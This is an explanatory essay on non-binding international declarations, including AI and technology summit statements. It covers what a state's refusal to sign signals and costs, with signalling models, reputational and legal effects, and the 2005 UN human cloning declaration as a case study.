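# What refusing to sign non-binding technology declarations signals and costs a state

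## Non-binding declarations and the ways a state can stay out of one

A non-binding declaration is a text in which states announce shared principles or aims without creating legal obligations. The Atlantic Charter, which Roosevelt and Churchill issued in 1941, set out their aims for the post-war world, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 set out principles for East–West relations in Europe. Governments now use such declarations for technology too. The Artemis Accords of 2020 cover the peaceful exploration of space, and several international summits on AI have ended with declarations since 2023.

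A state *endorses* a declaration when it joins publicly, whether by signing, by appearing on the host's list or by sending a notice later. Some states refuse, as the United States and the United Kingdom did with the statement that closed the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A refusal is a *signal* to the extent that others can infer the state's intentions from it, because a state with different intentions would have acted differently. Refusing may also disadvantage the state, even though the declaration would have imposed no legal duty.

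### How to recognise a non-binding text

The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that works to codify international law, is drafting guidance on these texts. In 2026 it provisionally adopted a definition of them as written agreements between states or international organisations that, "as such", create no rights or obligations and have no other binding legal effect under international law (reproduced in Santalova, 2026, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). A state that breaks such an agreement owes no reparations, and its partners gain no legal right to retaliate.

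Drafters use vocabulary to show whether a text is binding. In a submission to the Commission, the United States explained that it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts, and that its negotiators are supposed to write "should" or "intend to" in non-binding ones. The choice of word can also matter within a treaty. Article 4.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change provides that developed countries "should" pursue targets for cutting emissions, and the Obama administration relied on that word when it joined without asking Congress. Declarations also usually lack a ratification clause, so no parliament has to vote on the text once a minister has endorsed it.

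Vocabulary is only a rough guide to whether a text is binding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) found "shall" in 45% of the more formal non-binding texts that the US government had joined, and in 31% even of those that expressly disclaimed binding force. Lawyers therefore look to what the participants intended. Fife, reporting as chair of the Commission's drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026), explained that a clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to establish that intention, though other provisions could contradict it. Without such a clause, they have to weigh the wording and circumstances together. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding, as the US State Department noted in a 1994 memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*.

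States sometimes disagree about whether an agreement between them is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted it was binding. In the 1990s the United States considered certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom binding, but those partners did not. A government's worry that it will later be held to a "non-binding" text may therefore be sincere.

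### Legal form is only one of three dimensions

"Non-binding" does not mean "undemanding". Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three features of an agreement:

- legal form, meaning whether the text binds or not;
- substance, meaning how far a state would have to change its policies in order to comply (a deep commitment requires a lot of change, and a shallow one may just restate existing policy);
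- structure, meaning whether any institution monitors what states do and responds when they fall short.

An agreement's legal force and its effect on what states do can vary independently. The Basel Accords on bank capital are not legally binding, yet they are the basis for binding banking rules in national law. By contrast, the arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2002 put into legal form reductions that both presidents had already announced. Bush had first proposed a non-binding deal, but Putin insisted on a treaty.

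Raustiala treats legal form as binary, and depth and review as matters of degree. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, prefer a spectrum that runs from fully binding treaties to purely political positions. *Soft law*, the usual name for non-binding texts and standards meant to guide conduct, gradually gives way to purely political positions as commitments weaken. Raustiala's scheme is more useful for interpreting refusals. All non-binding declarations have the same legal form, so they differ in depth and review, and a state that rejects a deep text with annual reporting has refused much more than one that declines to sign a page of shared values.

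Depth also differs between states under the same text. Raustiala observes that powerful states can usually shape commitments to suit themselves, which leaves weaker states with more of the adjustment, and that the states facing the deepest change are the least likely to take part. Suppose a declaration provides that governments should inspect every laboratory that synthesises DNA to order. A state with no such laboratories can endorse it without changing anything it does. If that state still refuses, the burden of inspection is very unlikely to be the reason, and its relations with the host or with its allies are worth examining.

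### Why governments choose the form

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, lists four attractions of informal agreements: governments avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid the politics of ratification, reach agreement quickly and quietly, and can modify or renounce the agreement later. Declarations also offer speed, flexibility and freedom from ratification, but not quiet, because governments write them to be read, often at a summit with the press present.

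It is harder to explain why a state would negotiate a text at length and then declare it unenforceable than why it would sign a treaty or sign nothing. Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations.

The simplest reason for states to use a non-binding declaration is coordination. When every state cares more about following the same rule as the others than about which rule it is, any agreed text is enough, and a non-binding one takes less paperwork.

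Their second explanation, loss avoidance, rests on the fact that international sanctions destroy value without compensating anyone. When a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers, but the state it wronged gains nothing from that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breach destroys cooperation worth 10 to the parties combined. Under a non-binding text, the chance of a breach is 30% and the fallout destroys a further 2, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. A treaty cuts the chance to 20%, but the fallout now destroys 20. The parties are therefore worse off under the treaty, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6, even though it deters more breaches.

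Guzman and Meyer's delegation theory is that states choose soft law when they are unsure whether today's rule will suit future circumstances. Soft law carries a lower penalty for deviating, which makes it easier for a leading state to abandon an outdated rule and bring others with it. This explanation seems to fit a fast-moving technology best, but the lower penalty also makes it easier for states to deviate out of opportunism. The last explanation, which is less relevant to declarations, concerns rulings by international tribunals and standards from international organisations. These can shape expectations even among states that never consented to them.

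Domestic law also matters, perhaps most in the United States, where the president can join a non-binding text on practically any subject without Congress. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Since September 2023 the executive has had to report the more significant non-binding texts to Congress and publish them, with exceptions for defence and intelligence, but only after joining them.

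### How common these texts are

Nobody had a good count of non-binding agreements, even for one country, until Bradley and colleagues built two databases. The first holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The second holds more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies. The researchers put documents with "declaration" in the title in the second database because those vary so much in style and detail. Only 11 of the 82 agencies and offices they examined had substantial collections online, so they filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments. About 13% of the joint statements and 9% of the formal agreements deal mainly with science, space and technology.

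Binding agreements have meanwhile become rarer. Clinton averaged 257 executive agreements (binding deals made without the Senate's two-thirds vote) a year, and Obama averaged 148. By 2016, the last year compared, non-binding texts in the databases were beginning to outnumber binding ones.

The rise is probably real but hard to measure. Older records are less likely to exist in digital form, which exaggerates growth. The Defense Department had identified some 6,000 relevant documents but handed over only several hundred, so an unknown number of non-binding texts are missing from the count. Nearly all the officials the researchers interviewed said that their agencies were relying more on such texts, and most of the foreign experts they surveyed reported the same in their own countries. The databases contain only texts that the United States joined, so they cannot show how many it declined or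 whether declining is unusual.

### Ways of staying out

How a state can stay out of a declaration depends on the procedure. Many summit declarations are open for endorsement, and the host publishes a list of the states that endorsed but doesn't record refusals. A state can therefore stay out by not responding. Its silence is hard to interpret, because a government that objected and one that overlooked the invitation are both absent from the list.

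Voting records states' positions better than signing does. Most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so they work much like declarations, but each member can vote for, vote against, abstain or miss the vote. A vote against is open opposition. An abstention might reflect mild disagreement, divided ministries at home or a wish to offend neither side. When a body adopts a text by consensus, a state that dislikes the text can let it pass and publicly dissociate itself from all or part of it.

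A state can attach an *explanation of position* to any of these choices, recording why it joined, abstained or refused. These statements are often the best available evidence of motive, but governments write them with a diplomatic audience in mind, and a government that is simply following an ally will rarely say so publicly.

Two further options fall between staying out and joining. The first is to endorse a declaration with stated reservations. A reservation to a treaty changes the state's legal obligations, but a non-binding declaration creates none, so the reservation is only public notice of which parts the state does not intend to follow. The headline count still records a full endorsement. The second option is to offer a rival text. Drafting one and finding co-sponsors takes effort, which suggests that the state cares about the subject. The rival may be stricter, weaker, or nearly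 identical but under different leadership, and one has to read both texts to find out.

### Refusers and other non-signers

A *non-signer* is any state that has not joined a declaration, for whatever reason. A *refuser* is a non-signer that the host invited and that was able to join. News reports rarely distinguish the two.

A delegation needs its own government's permission to join a declaration, and getting it can take longer than a summit lasts. An official of the US Federal Trade Commission described the State Department's review of the commission's non-binding agreements as little more than an exchange of emails. British guidance requires the same consultation between departments for a non-binding memorandum as for a treaty. In Canada, the foreign ministry usually has to approve non-binding texts, and the cabinet must also approve any that would bring a major shift in policy. Australia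 and Germany also direct their agencies to clear drafts with the foreign ministry. A delegation that receives the final wording on the last evening may therefore be unable to endorse it the next morning, even if it supports the text.

A hypothetical case shows how counts of non-signers can mislead. A summit on DNA synthesis ends with a declaration that 60 states endorse. The UN has 193 members, so a newspaper reports that 133 countries have not signed. But the organisers had included only 88 states, so 105 of those 133 were never part of the process. Of the other 28, three had caretaker governments without authority to join anything, 14 were waiting for clearance at home, and 11 had decided against the text. Six weeks later, nine of the 14 get clearance and join. The number of non-signers drops to 124 and commentators remark on the declaration's growing support, although all 11 states that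 decided against it still refuse. The five states still waiting are hard to classify, because at some point a slow clearance becomes a refusal, and an outsider cannot easily tell when.

Claims that refusers later change their position need the same care. *Formal convergence* means that a refuser later endorses the same text or its successor, so the nine late joiners are not examples of it. *Convergence in substance* means that a refuser adopts the conduct the text describes, which it can do without endorsing the text. A state can also endorse the text without adopting the conduct.

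### Six reasons to refuse

Guzman and Meyer mention in passing three reasons for keeping out of an agreement entirely: a government sees no gain in it, expects to do better by waiting, or would have to give up too much to get in. All three concern the terms of the bargain. A declaration is also a public event with a host and a guest list, which adds further motives. A refuser may have any of these six reasons:

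- It objects to the content. It rejects a principle in the text, or a phrase that matters in its politics at home.
- It objects to the forum. It may accept every line and still want the UN, or a smaller club of allies, to handle the subject.
- It objects to the host, and does not want to hand a rival government a diplomatic success.
- It objects to the constraint. It may share the aims but want its hands free. This can be a reasonable worry even without legal force, because officials tend to carry out what their government has announced and legislatures sometimes write such texts into law, as the US Congress did with the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds.
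- It wants a stronger text, and thinks that endorsing a weak one would take the pressure off.
- It is following an ally whose goodwill it values more than the declaration.

A state may have several of these reasons at once and admit to only one. The fourth and fifth are opposites, since one state fears that the declaration will restrict it and the other complains that it will restrict nobody, but the host's list of signatories omits both states without showing why.

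## What theory says a refusal can reveal and cost

Some governments refuse to sign non-binding declarations, even though this annoys the host and brings bad headlines. Either signing has more drawbacks for them than it seems to, or they gain something by refusing, and observers may be able to work out which. If signing had no drawbacks and created no duty, every invited government should sign, whatever it planned to do afterwards, and observers would learn nothing from a signature.

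### When free statements carry information

A statement is *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that the receiver does not, and a receiver whose response affects both of them. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range containing the true value. Under some further assumptions, the reports become more informative as the two sides' interests converge.

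Suppose that a state's willingness to restrain a technology lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that other governments want to trust the state exactly as much as it deserves. The state wants 0.1 more trust than it deserves. It can't credibly announce a willingness of 0.5, because a state at 0.4 would announce the same thing. But it can credibly reveal whether it is above or below 0.3. Other governments then set their trust at the average for that range, which is 0.65 for the upper range and 0.15 for the lower. A state at 0.2 would like trust of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits to being in the lower range. Too much trust would be awkward for it, since partners would expect it to do things it doesn't want to do. If the state wanted at least 0.25 more trust than it deserved, no announcement would be credible.

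Refusing to sign a declaration can amount to admitting a low commitment to it. A government that does not intend to follow the text may prefer its partners to expect little of it. But a government that wants others to greatly overestimate its commitment will sign.

Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, is more pessimistic about informal agreements. In his model, some states want to cooperate whatever their partner does, while others gain by cheating. If joining requires long negotiations and ratification, the states with most to gain from cheating stay out. If joining requires neither, every state joins, and those that gain by cheating then cheat. Verdier concludes that informal governance is "uninformative". States that plan to cheat in his model always want their partners to trust them, so they lack the reason to be candid that the state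 at 0.2 had.

### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence showed how a cost can make a signal credible. Employers can't observe ability directly, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree reveals ability even when the course taught nothing useful. The signal works because it is more costly for the less able. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) applies the same condition to diplomacy, where a credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest state but need not cost an honest one anything.

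Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, shows how the burden of joining an institution determines what others learn from a state's choice. One state decides whether to join, and a second state, which doesn't know whether the first is reliable, decides whether to cooperate with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable state, while an unreliable state can get 8 by cheating its partner but incurs a penalty of 4, leaving it with 4. If the burden of joining is 1, both kinds of state have reason to join. If it is 5, a reliable state still gains 1, but an unreliable state would lose 1 and stays out. If it is 7, neither joins. Joining therefore shows that a state is reliable only when the burden is 5, and in that case staying out shows that it is unreliable.

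Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state can make a signal costly, *tying hands* and *sinking costs*. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down, such as punishment by voters for a broken public promise (an "audience cost"). A leader sinks costs by incurring them up front, for example by mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct, and that combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

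| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Possible example for a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Overruling a powerful industry at home in order to sign |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | Announcing the pledge to voters on television |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Funding a secretariat every year |
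| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the state recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Paying a deposit that inspectors return if the state complies |

Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible than a free one only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. Signing an ordinary declaration ties a government's hands slightly and imposes little other cost, so Quek's results suggest that the signature alone should persuade hardly anyone.

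In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk. Even large sunk costs, incurred up front, can fail to convince rivals, because an aggressive United States would gain more from reassuring them than a restrained one would, and would accept the costs just as readily.

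### Why a refusal can be more informative than a signature

When most states sign, a refusal stands out. Bayes' rule shows by how much it should change an observer's beliefs:

P(restrained, given refusal) = P(refusal, given restrained) × P(restrained) ÷ P(refusal)

Suppose an observer initially sees a 0.30 probability that a state intends to restrain its use of some technology. Suppose also that states that intend to do so sign the declaration with probability 0.95, and other states with probability 0.80.

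- The chance that a state is restrained and signs is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The chance that it is unrestrained and signs is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. After a signature, the observer's belief in restraint is 0.285 ÷ 0.845, or about 0.34.
- The chance that a state is restrained and refuses is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. The chance that it is unrestrained and refuses is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. After a refusal, the belief is 0.015 ÷ 0.155, or about 0.10.

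The signature raises the belief that the state is restrained by 4 percentage points, and the refusal lowers it by 20. The effects differ because a restrained state is only about 1.2 times as likely to sign as an unrestrained one, but an unrestrained state is four times as likely to refuse. If most states stayed out, a signature would be the more informative act. But rarity alone doesn't make an act informative. If both kinds of state refused with probability 0.05, a refusal would be rare and would reveal nothing about restraint.

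This calculation treats all restrained states alike, but some of them may refuse because they want a stronger text. Suppose the 0.30 consists of 0.25 for states content with the text, which refuse with probability 0.05 (perhaps because an ally asked them to), and 0.05 for states that want a stronger text, which refuse with probability 0.5. The probability that a state is restrained and refuses is now 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0375. The probability that it is unrestrained and refuses is still 0.14, so the belief that a state is restrained, given that it refused, is 0.0375 ÷ 0.1775, or about 0.21.

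A small group of principled objectors, one state in twenty, is enough to double an observer's belief that a refusing state is restrained. Two-thirds of the restrained refusers are now states that wanted stronger rules. To tell them from the states that wanted no rules at all, an observer needs to look at the reasons each state gave and what it did next.

### Reasons and later conduct

A stated reason helps observers identify a refuser's motive only if states with other motives rarely give it. Suppose that 80% of the refusers that want a stronger text say so publicly, and that 10% of the unrestrained refusers give the same explanation. If no other refuser gives it, a state that does so is restrained with probability 0.02 ÷ 0.034, or about 0.59. But unrestrained refusers can easily give this explanation too. If half of them do, the probability falls to about 0.22, almost exactly what it was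 before any state explained its refusal.

Yoder's analysis gives some idea of when a state might misstate its motives. A state trying to look harmless has an incentive to attribute uncooperative behaviour to an issue its audience cares little about. China's claims in the South China Sea, for example, could reflect an interest in natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would worry much less about resources or identity than about military power or shipping, so China has reason to emphasise identity whatever its real motive.

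By contrast, a state that is openly bargaining may exaggerate how far apart the two sides are, but Yoder argues that it will be honest about which issues matter most to it, because it wants concessions on those. This suggests that if a government that refuses to sign is still trying to change the text, its choice of which clause to attack is probably informative, though the strength of its language is less so. If it mainly wants to calm others' fears, even its choice of clause is suspect.

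A government's later conduct is better evidence of its reasons for refusing when that conduct is hard to fake. If a government refuses a declaration on DNA synthesis as too weak and then requires stricter inspections at home than the declaration called for, it has done something that a government opposed to inspections would avoid.

Doing nothing is harder to interpret because, as Yoder points out, even a state with compatible aims may withhold cooperation while a stronger power is willing to supply the benefit alone. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was happy to let Britain maintain it. Cooperation can also mislead, since a rising power that is still weak has reason to behave well until it becomes difficult to oppose.

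### The refuser's decision

Once a government has signed, it can keep the pledge or break it. Let *B* be everything it gains by joining instead of refusing, including any costs of refusing that it avoids. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *q* the probability that others detect a breach, and *L* the loss to the government if they do. A purely calculating government would take the cheaper of compliance and breach, so it refuses when

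*B* < min(*C*, *q* × *L*)

Suppose that *B* is 3, *C* is 10 and *L* is 5. Without monitoring, *q* might be 0.2, so the expected cost of breaking the pledge is 1, and the government signs with no intention of complying. If the declaration provides for annual review and *q* rises to 0.8, the expected cost of a breach is 4 and the government refuses. Its intentions have not changed, but review has turned an insincere signature into a refusal. A declaration with serious review may therefore attract fewer signatures than one without it and still be the better guide to what its signers will do. (Part of that advantage is a selection effect, since the unwilling have stayed out.)

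Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, concedes that reputational penalties for a breach are limited and unpredictable. Third parties often can't observe what happened, and without a neutral adjudicator the injured state has trouble proving the other side was at fault. The loss also depends on who commits the breach. Lipson adds in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a state with a poor record of keeping promises risks little by making another.

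The states that others trust least have the smallest *L*, and so the least reason to refuse. A government whose officials will carry out whatever it signs cannot choose breach, so it compares only *B* with *C*. With the numbers above, it refuses the declaration even when there is no monitoring, whereas a cynical government would sign despite disliking the policy just as much. A refusal can therefore be evidence both that a state does not intend restraint and that it keeps its word.

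### Five possible costs of refusing

Refusing may impose costs of five kinds:

- **Reputation.** Other governments may come to regard the refuser as an unhelpful partner.
- **Lost influence over the text.** If the signatories revise the declaration or build standards on it, the refuser may have no say in the wording.
- **Exclusion from follow-up bodies.** Signatories may set up working groups, share data or hold technical meetings that are open only to one another.
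- **Retaliation.** The host or its allies may withhold something the refuser wants on an unrelated subject.
- **Criticism at home.** Opposition parties, scientists, companies or voters may object that the government has isolated the country.

The harm to a state that refuses to sign varies considerably from one declaration to another. If a summit statement has no successor and no secretariat, the state has nothing to be excluded from. Where there is a follow-up process, a state that can join later loses only the influence it would have had in the meantime. It may also have gained some influence before refusing, because negotiators sometimes soften a text to keep a reluctant state in. Other states are unlikely to retaliate over a refusal to sign a statement of shared values, because retaliation would harm their own interests. Voters at home might even praise the refusal if they dislike the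 host or the policy.

### How far a refusal damages a reputation

Lipson and Guzman both explain that reputation supports promises because a state that breaks a treaty it has signed loses standing. Neither account gives much reason to expect a state to lose standing by refusing to sign, since it has made no promise to break. A government that signs only what it intends to carry out might even become more credible.

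The damage to reputation from refusing must therefore concern something broader than keeping promises. *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation* objects that scholars of international relations often equate reputation with the credibility of a state's commitments. Governments may also care whether others think them responsible or decent. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on a blog about international law, made this argument about the Rome Statute, the binding treaty that created the court. It argued that states far from any war improved their reputations by joining a treaty that required no sacrifice from them, while the United States damaged its own by staying out, even though it committed forces abroad to keep the peace.

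How much others should infer from such a refusal depends on the reason for it. Verdier attributes the American position on the court to fear that the court's members would use it against US military personnel. If he is right, the refusal shows that the United States is wary of foreign courts judging its soldiers, but says very little about whether it would honour a trade agreement.

Downs and Jones (2002) generalize this objection in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*. They argue that when a state breaks an agreement, others have reason to doubt it only on agreements that it values no more than the broken one and where similar pressures make compliance harder or easier. All but the newest states therefore have several reputations. Downs and Jones were writing about breaches, but their reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to refusals. A state that rejects an AI declaration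 because of a clause on sharing software may be a doubtful partner for other technology-sharing schemes, but its partners have no reason to doubt it on fisheries. Most declarations also matter less to a state than its alliances do, so refusing one should not make its allies nervous about their security.

Reputations may also belong to governments more than to states. Standard signalling models assume that a state's underlying aims, its "type", stay fixed. Patell and Guest object that officials change, and that the same officials can change their minds. If observers attribute a refusal to a particular president, the next president may inherit little of the damage. Reputation also deters leaders less because they may have left office before the damage occurs.

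On balance, the objection is persuasive for a single refusal, which probably does little harm to a state's reputation, and only on closely related subjects. But if a state rejects one declaration after another on the same technology, under governments of different parties, observers can no longer attribute the refusals to one leader or one badly drafted clause.

### Outside options

Exclusion may be a more serious threat than a damaged reputation, depending on the refuser's alternatives. Verdier argues that informal cooperation can survive without enforcement when states have an *outside option*, meaning another partner they can turn to. If a reliable state has no other partner, a cheat can exploit it indefinitely, because the reliable state still prefers a bad bargain to none. If it can find another partner, it can abandon the cheat for good. In Verdier's model, this punishment is harsher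 than the single round of retaliation that enforces a treaty, and it keeps states honest if they have only a modest amount to gain by cheating. The threat works because the cheat knows its current partner is reliable, and a replacement might not be.

The same reasoning applies to a state deciding whether to join at all. If the signatories offer shared data or research partnerships that the state can get elsewhere, it loses little by being excluded. If they control the only supply, exclusion could do more harm than all the other consequences of refusing combined. The same refusal can therefore harm one state much more than another. A country with a large market and its own research base can do without a seat in a working group, while a small country that buys its equipment from the signatories may not be able to.

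A state's alternatives also depend on how divided the world is. Verdier compares the Concert of Europe, the informal system of conferences among five great powers after 1815, with the two hostile alliances of 1907. Under the Concert, a power negotiating with one of the others could still turn to the remaining three. By 1907 it had no alternative partners, and formal treaties had replaced informal conferences. In a similarly divided world today, a state would lose little by refusing the rival camp's declaration but a great deal by refusing its own camp's.

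These alternatives affect both what observers can infer from a refusal and what the refuser loses. A powerful state can refuse over a minor phrase because it loses little by refusing, but a state that depends on the host probably refuses only when it has a strong objection.

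## What a refusal does in international law

A government may also refuse to sign a declaration because it fears that the text will become binding. No state can sue another for ignoring a declaration, but lawyers can cite one as evidence of a duty that comes from another source of law.

### How a non-binding text can affect the law

*Customary international law* consists of unwritten rules that bind states in general. A custom exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments routinely send condolences when a foreign leader dies, but this is not a legal custom because none thinks it has a legal duty to send them.

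Because belief is hard to observe, lawyers look for it in the texts that states support. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a resolution cannot create a custom by itself or make up for absent or inconsistent state practice. The Commission uses "resolution" to include any text that states adopt at an intergovernmental conference. Such a text can be evidence that states already accept a rule, especially if it purports to state existing law, or it can encourage the practice from which a rule later develops. Texts from smaller groups, including most technology summits, usually carry less weight than those of the UN General Assembly.

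Non-binding texts can also guide the interpretation of treaties. Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, gives the example of the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose article on traditional knowledge is close to contradictory because the negotiators disagreed so deeply. The parties later drafted non-binding guidelines on the subject. Guzman and Meyer compare non-binding interpretations to US congressional committee reports, which courts routinely consult even though the reports are not law. Refusing a non-binding text therefore gives a state limited protection, because the state remains bound by any treaty it has ratified, and the other parties may use the rejected text to interpret that treaty.

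A declaration may also serve as a draft for a treaty. Shelton notes that a declaration preceded nearly all recent global human rights conventions, and that a principle from the 1972 Stockholm Declaration on the environment reappears almost word for word in the biodiversity convention. This poses little risk to a state that refuses to sign a declaration, because it can also decline to ratify the treaty.

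Domestic courts are less predictable. *Compliance without Ratification* (Friedman, 2021) quotes a South African judge who wrote in 1995 that his court could "derive assistance" from international law that it had no duty to follow. A government's refusal to sign a declaration does not prevent its own judges from using it in the same way.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) considered whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. States that considered the weapons illegal relied on a series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to the UN Charter. The court accepted that such resolutions can be evidence of opinio juris, the belief among states that a rule is legally binding. But several of these had passed with "substantial numbers of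 negative votes and abstentions", so the court found that, although they showed deep concern, they did not establish that states believed the weapons were illegal.

The resolutions' supporters replied that the Assembly had only applied the existing laws of war to a new weapon, and that states cannot abolish an existing rule by voting against a restatement of it. The Court instead concluded from the Assembly's reliance on general principles that no specific rule against nuclear weapons existed. If one had, the Assembly could simply have referred to it.

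It is unclear whether the negative votes alone would have defeated the claim, because the Court also found that some states' decades-long reliance on nuclear deterrence held back any new custom. In an earlier case, which the Commission quotes, the Court had required the practice behind a new rule to include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". A state with a large industry in some technology can therefore obstruct a new custom more effectively than a state with none, though its use of the technology probably matters more than its vote.

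### The persistent objector rule

If enough states object to an emerging custom, it never forms. If only a few object, it forms and binds the others, but the objectors can claim an exemption as *persistent objectors*. Suppose that inspecting DNA-synthesis laboratories is on its way to becoming a legal duty, and that one government opposes it. Under the Commission's conclusions, that government has to do the following:

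1. It objects before the custom has formed. A later objection has no effect.
2. It states unambiguously that it does not accept the emerging rule or does not intend to be bound. A written or spoken statement is enough.
3. It makes the objection known to other states. Complaining at home does not count.
4. It repeats the objection, before and after the custom forms, whenever silence would suggest that it had given up. It need not respond on every occasion, but its statements have to be broadly consistent.
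5. If another state disputes the exemption, it proves that it met these conditions.

A government that drops its objection loses the exemption. The Commission left open how the rule applies to peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which states may not depart.

Lawyers disagree about how often states have escaped a rule of customary international law by persistently objecting while it was forming. The International Law Commission describes this "persistent objector" exemption as widely accepted and says courts and governments invoke it fairly often. The American scholar Ted Stein, surveying the literature in 1985, could find no instance of a state claiming or receiving the exemption apart from two judgments of the International Court of Justice. In 1950 the Court held that Peru had repudiated an alleged Latin American custom on diplomatic asylum by not ratifying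 the treaties that contained it. In 1951 it held that a limit on the width of bays did not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. In both cases the Court had already found that the custom was not established, so neither result depended on the exemption. In a 2016 book, James Green found more state practice supporting the exemption and defended it.

The Commission gives the example of states that opposed letting coastal countries claim territorial seas 12 miles wide. This does little to settle the matter, because Britain and the United States, which had long favoured three miles, adopted 12 for themselves in 1987 and 1988. The exemption seems sound as doctrine, but it is hard to find a state that has used it to avoid an established duty for long.

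### What refusing adds to signing with an explanation

In 1992 the United States joined the Rio Declaration on the environment but entered what Shelton calls a "reservation" to the right to development. The International Law Commission treats explanations of position, like negative votes and abstentions, as possible evidence that a state does not accept a rule, and it does not require a persistent objection to take any particular form. A state that signs with a clear explanation can therefore achieve most of the legal effect of refusing.

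It can even preserve more than a silent refusal, because a government that is missing from the host's list of signatories has not clearly objected to anything.

Refusing has two legal advantages over signing with an explanation. First, it reduces the recorded support for the text, and the Commission calls that support "critical" to the text's value as evidence. A state that votes yes and then explains its doubts still adds to the majority, so a government that wants to stop a custom from forming at all has reason to vote no. Second, refusing keeps the state's record consistent. Others may take an endorsement as acceptance of the rules in the text and argue that a state that signed and objected has contradicted itself. Both advantages are larger when the text claims to state existing law than when it lists shared aims.

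### The 2005 cloning declaration

Scientists clone a human embryo by replacing an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell. In reproductive cloning they would implant the embryo to produce a child, while in therapeutic cloning they harvest stem cells from it. In 2001 the UN General Assembly took up a request from France and Germany for a treaty against reproductive cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) recounts that some states feared a ban on reproductive cloning alone would implicitly approve therapeutic cloning, while others refused to give up therapeutic research. After four years the Assembly settled for a declaration that called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. This wording left states room to disagree about whether the prohibition covered therapeutic cloning.

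The Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*, an official history of the talks, lists ten more delegations that later reported how they had meant to vote. With them, the count is 91 to 35, with 39 abstentions. Either way, fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported the text.

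The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records how opponents had explained their position when the Assembly's legal committee voted in February. The British delegate said that the declaration was non-binding and did not reflect a consensus, and that Britain would continue to permit therapeutic cloning research. Belgium and Sweden did not consider themselves bound by it. Japan, which had decided the previous July to allow cloned embryos for research, said its policy was unaffected.

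The declaration did not bind even the states that supported it, so no state needed to vote against it to avoid being bound. But the negative votes and the explanations given for them made it very hard to cite the text later as proof that states considered therapeutic cloning unlawful. The Dutch delegate made a similar point, saying that the votes against showed how far the world was from banning it.

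The votes did not reliably reflect national policy. Canada and Norway voted no although both already prohibited every form of human cloning. Norway saw no merit in a non-binding declaration, and Canada objected that the text dealt with reproductive rights. Russia voted yes but hoped that states would still allow therapeutic cloning. Many states that voted no also condemned reproductive cloning, and Britain urged every state to ban it. This shared opposition is still weak evidence of customary law, since a government that asks others to pass a ban may not believe that international law already requires one.

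Britain did as it had announced. Scientists in Newcastle, who had held a licence since 2004, reported in May 2005 that they had cloned a human embryo. In 2008 Parliament allowed licensed researchers to create embryos combining human and animal material. Spain had co-sponsored a resolution for a total ban in 2003, but after a change of government it voted against the declaration. It legalised therapeutic cloning in 2007.

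Australia voted for the declaration and still kept much the same freedom to permit therapeutic cloning that Britain had defended by voting no. In December 2006 its House of Representatives voted 82 to 62 to allow the practice, although Prime Minister John Howard opposed the bill, as JURIST's *Australia ends ban on stem cell cloning* (2006) reported. The Parliament of Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction … Amendment Act* (2006) lets researchers create cloned embryos under licence. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years for creating one without a licence and 15 years for placing one in a human or animal body. Australia could argue that this law was compatible with the declaration's "inasmuch as" wording.

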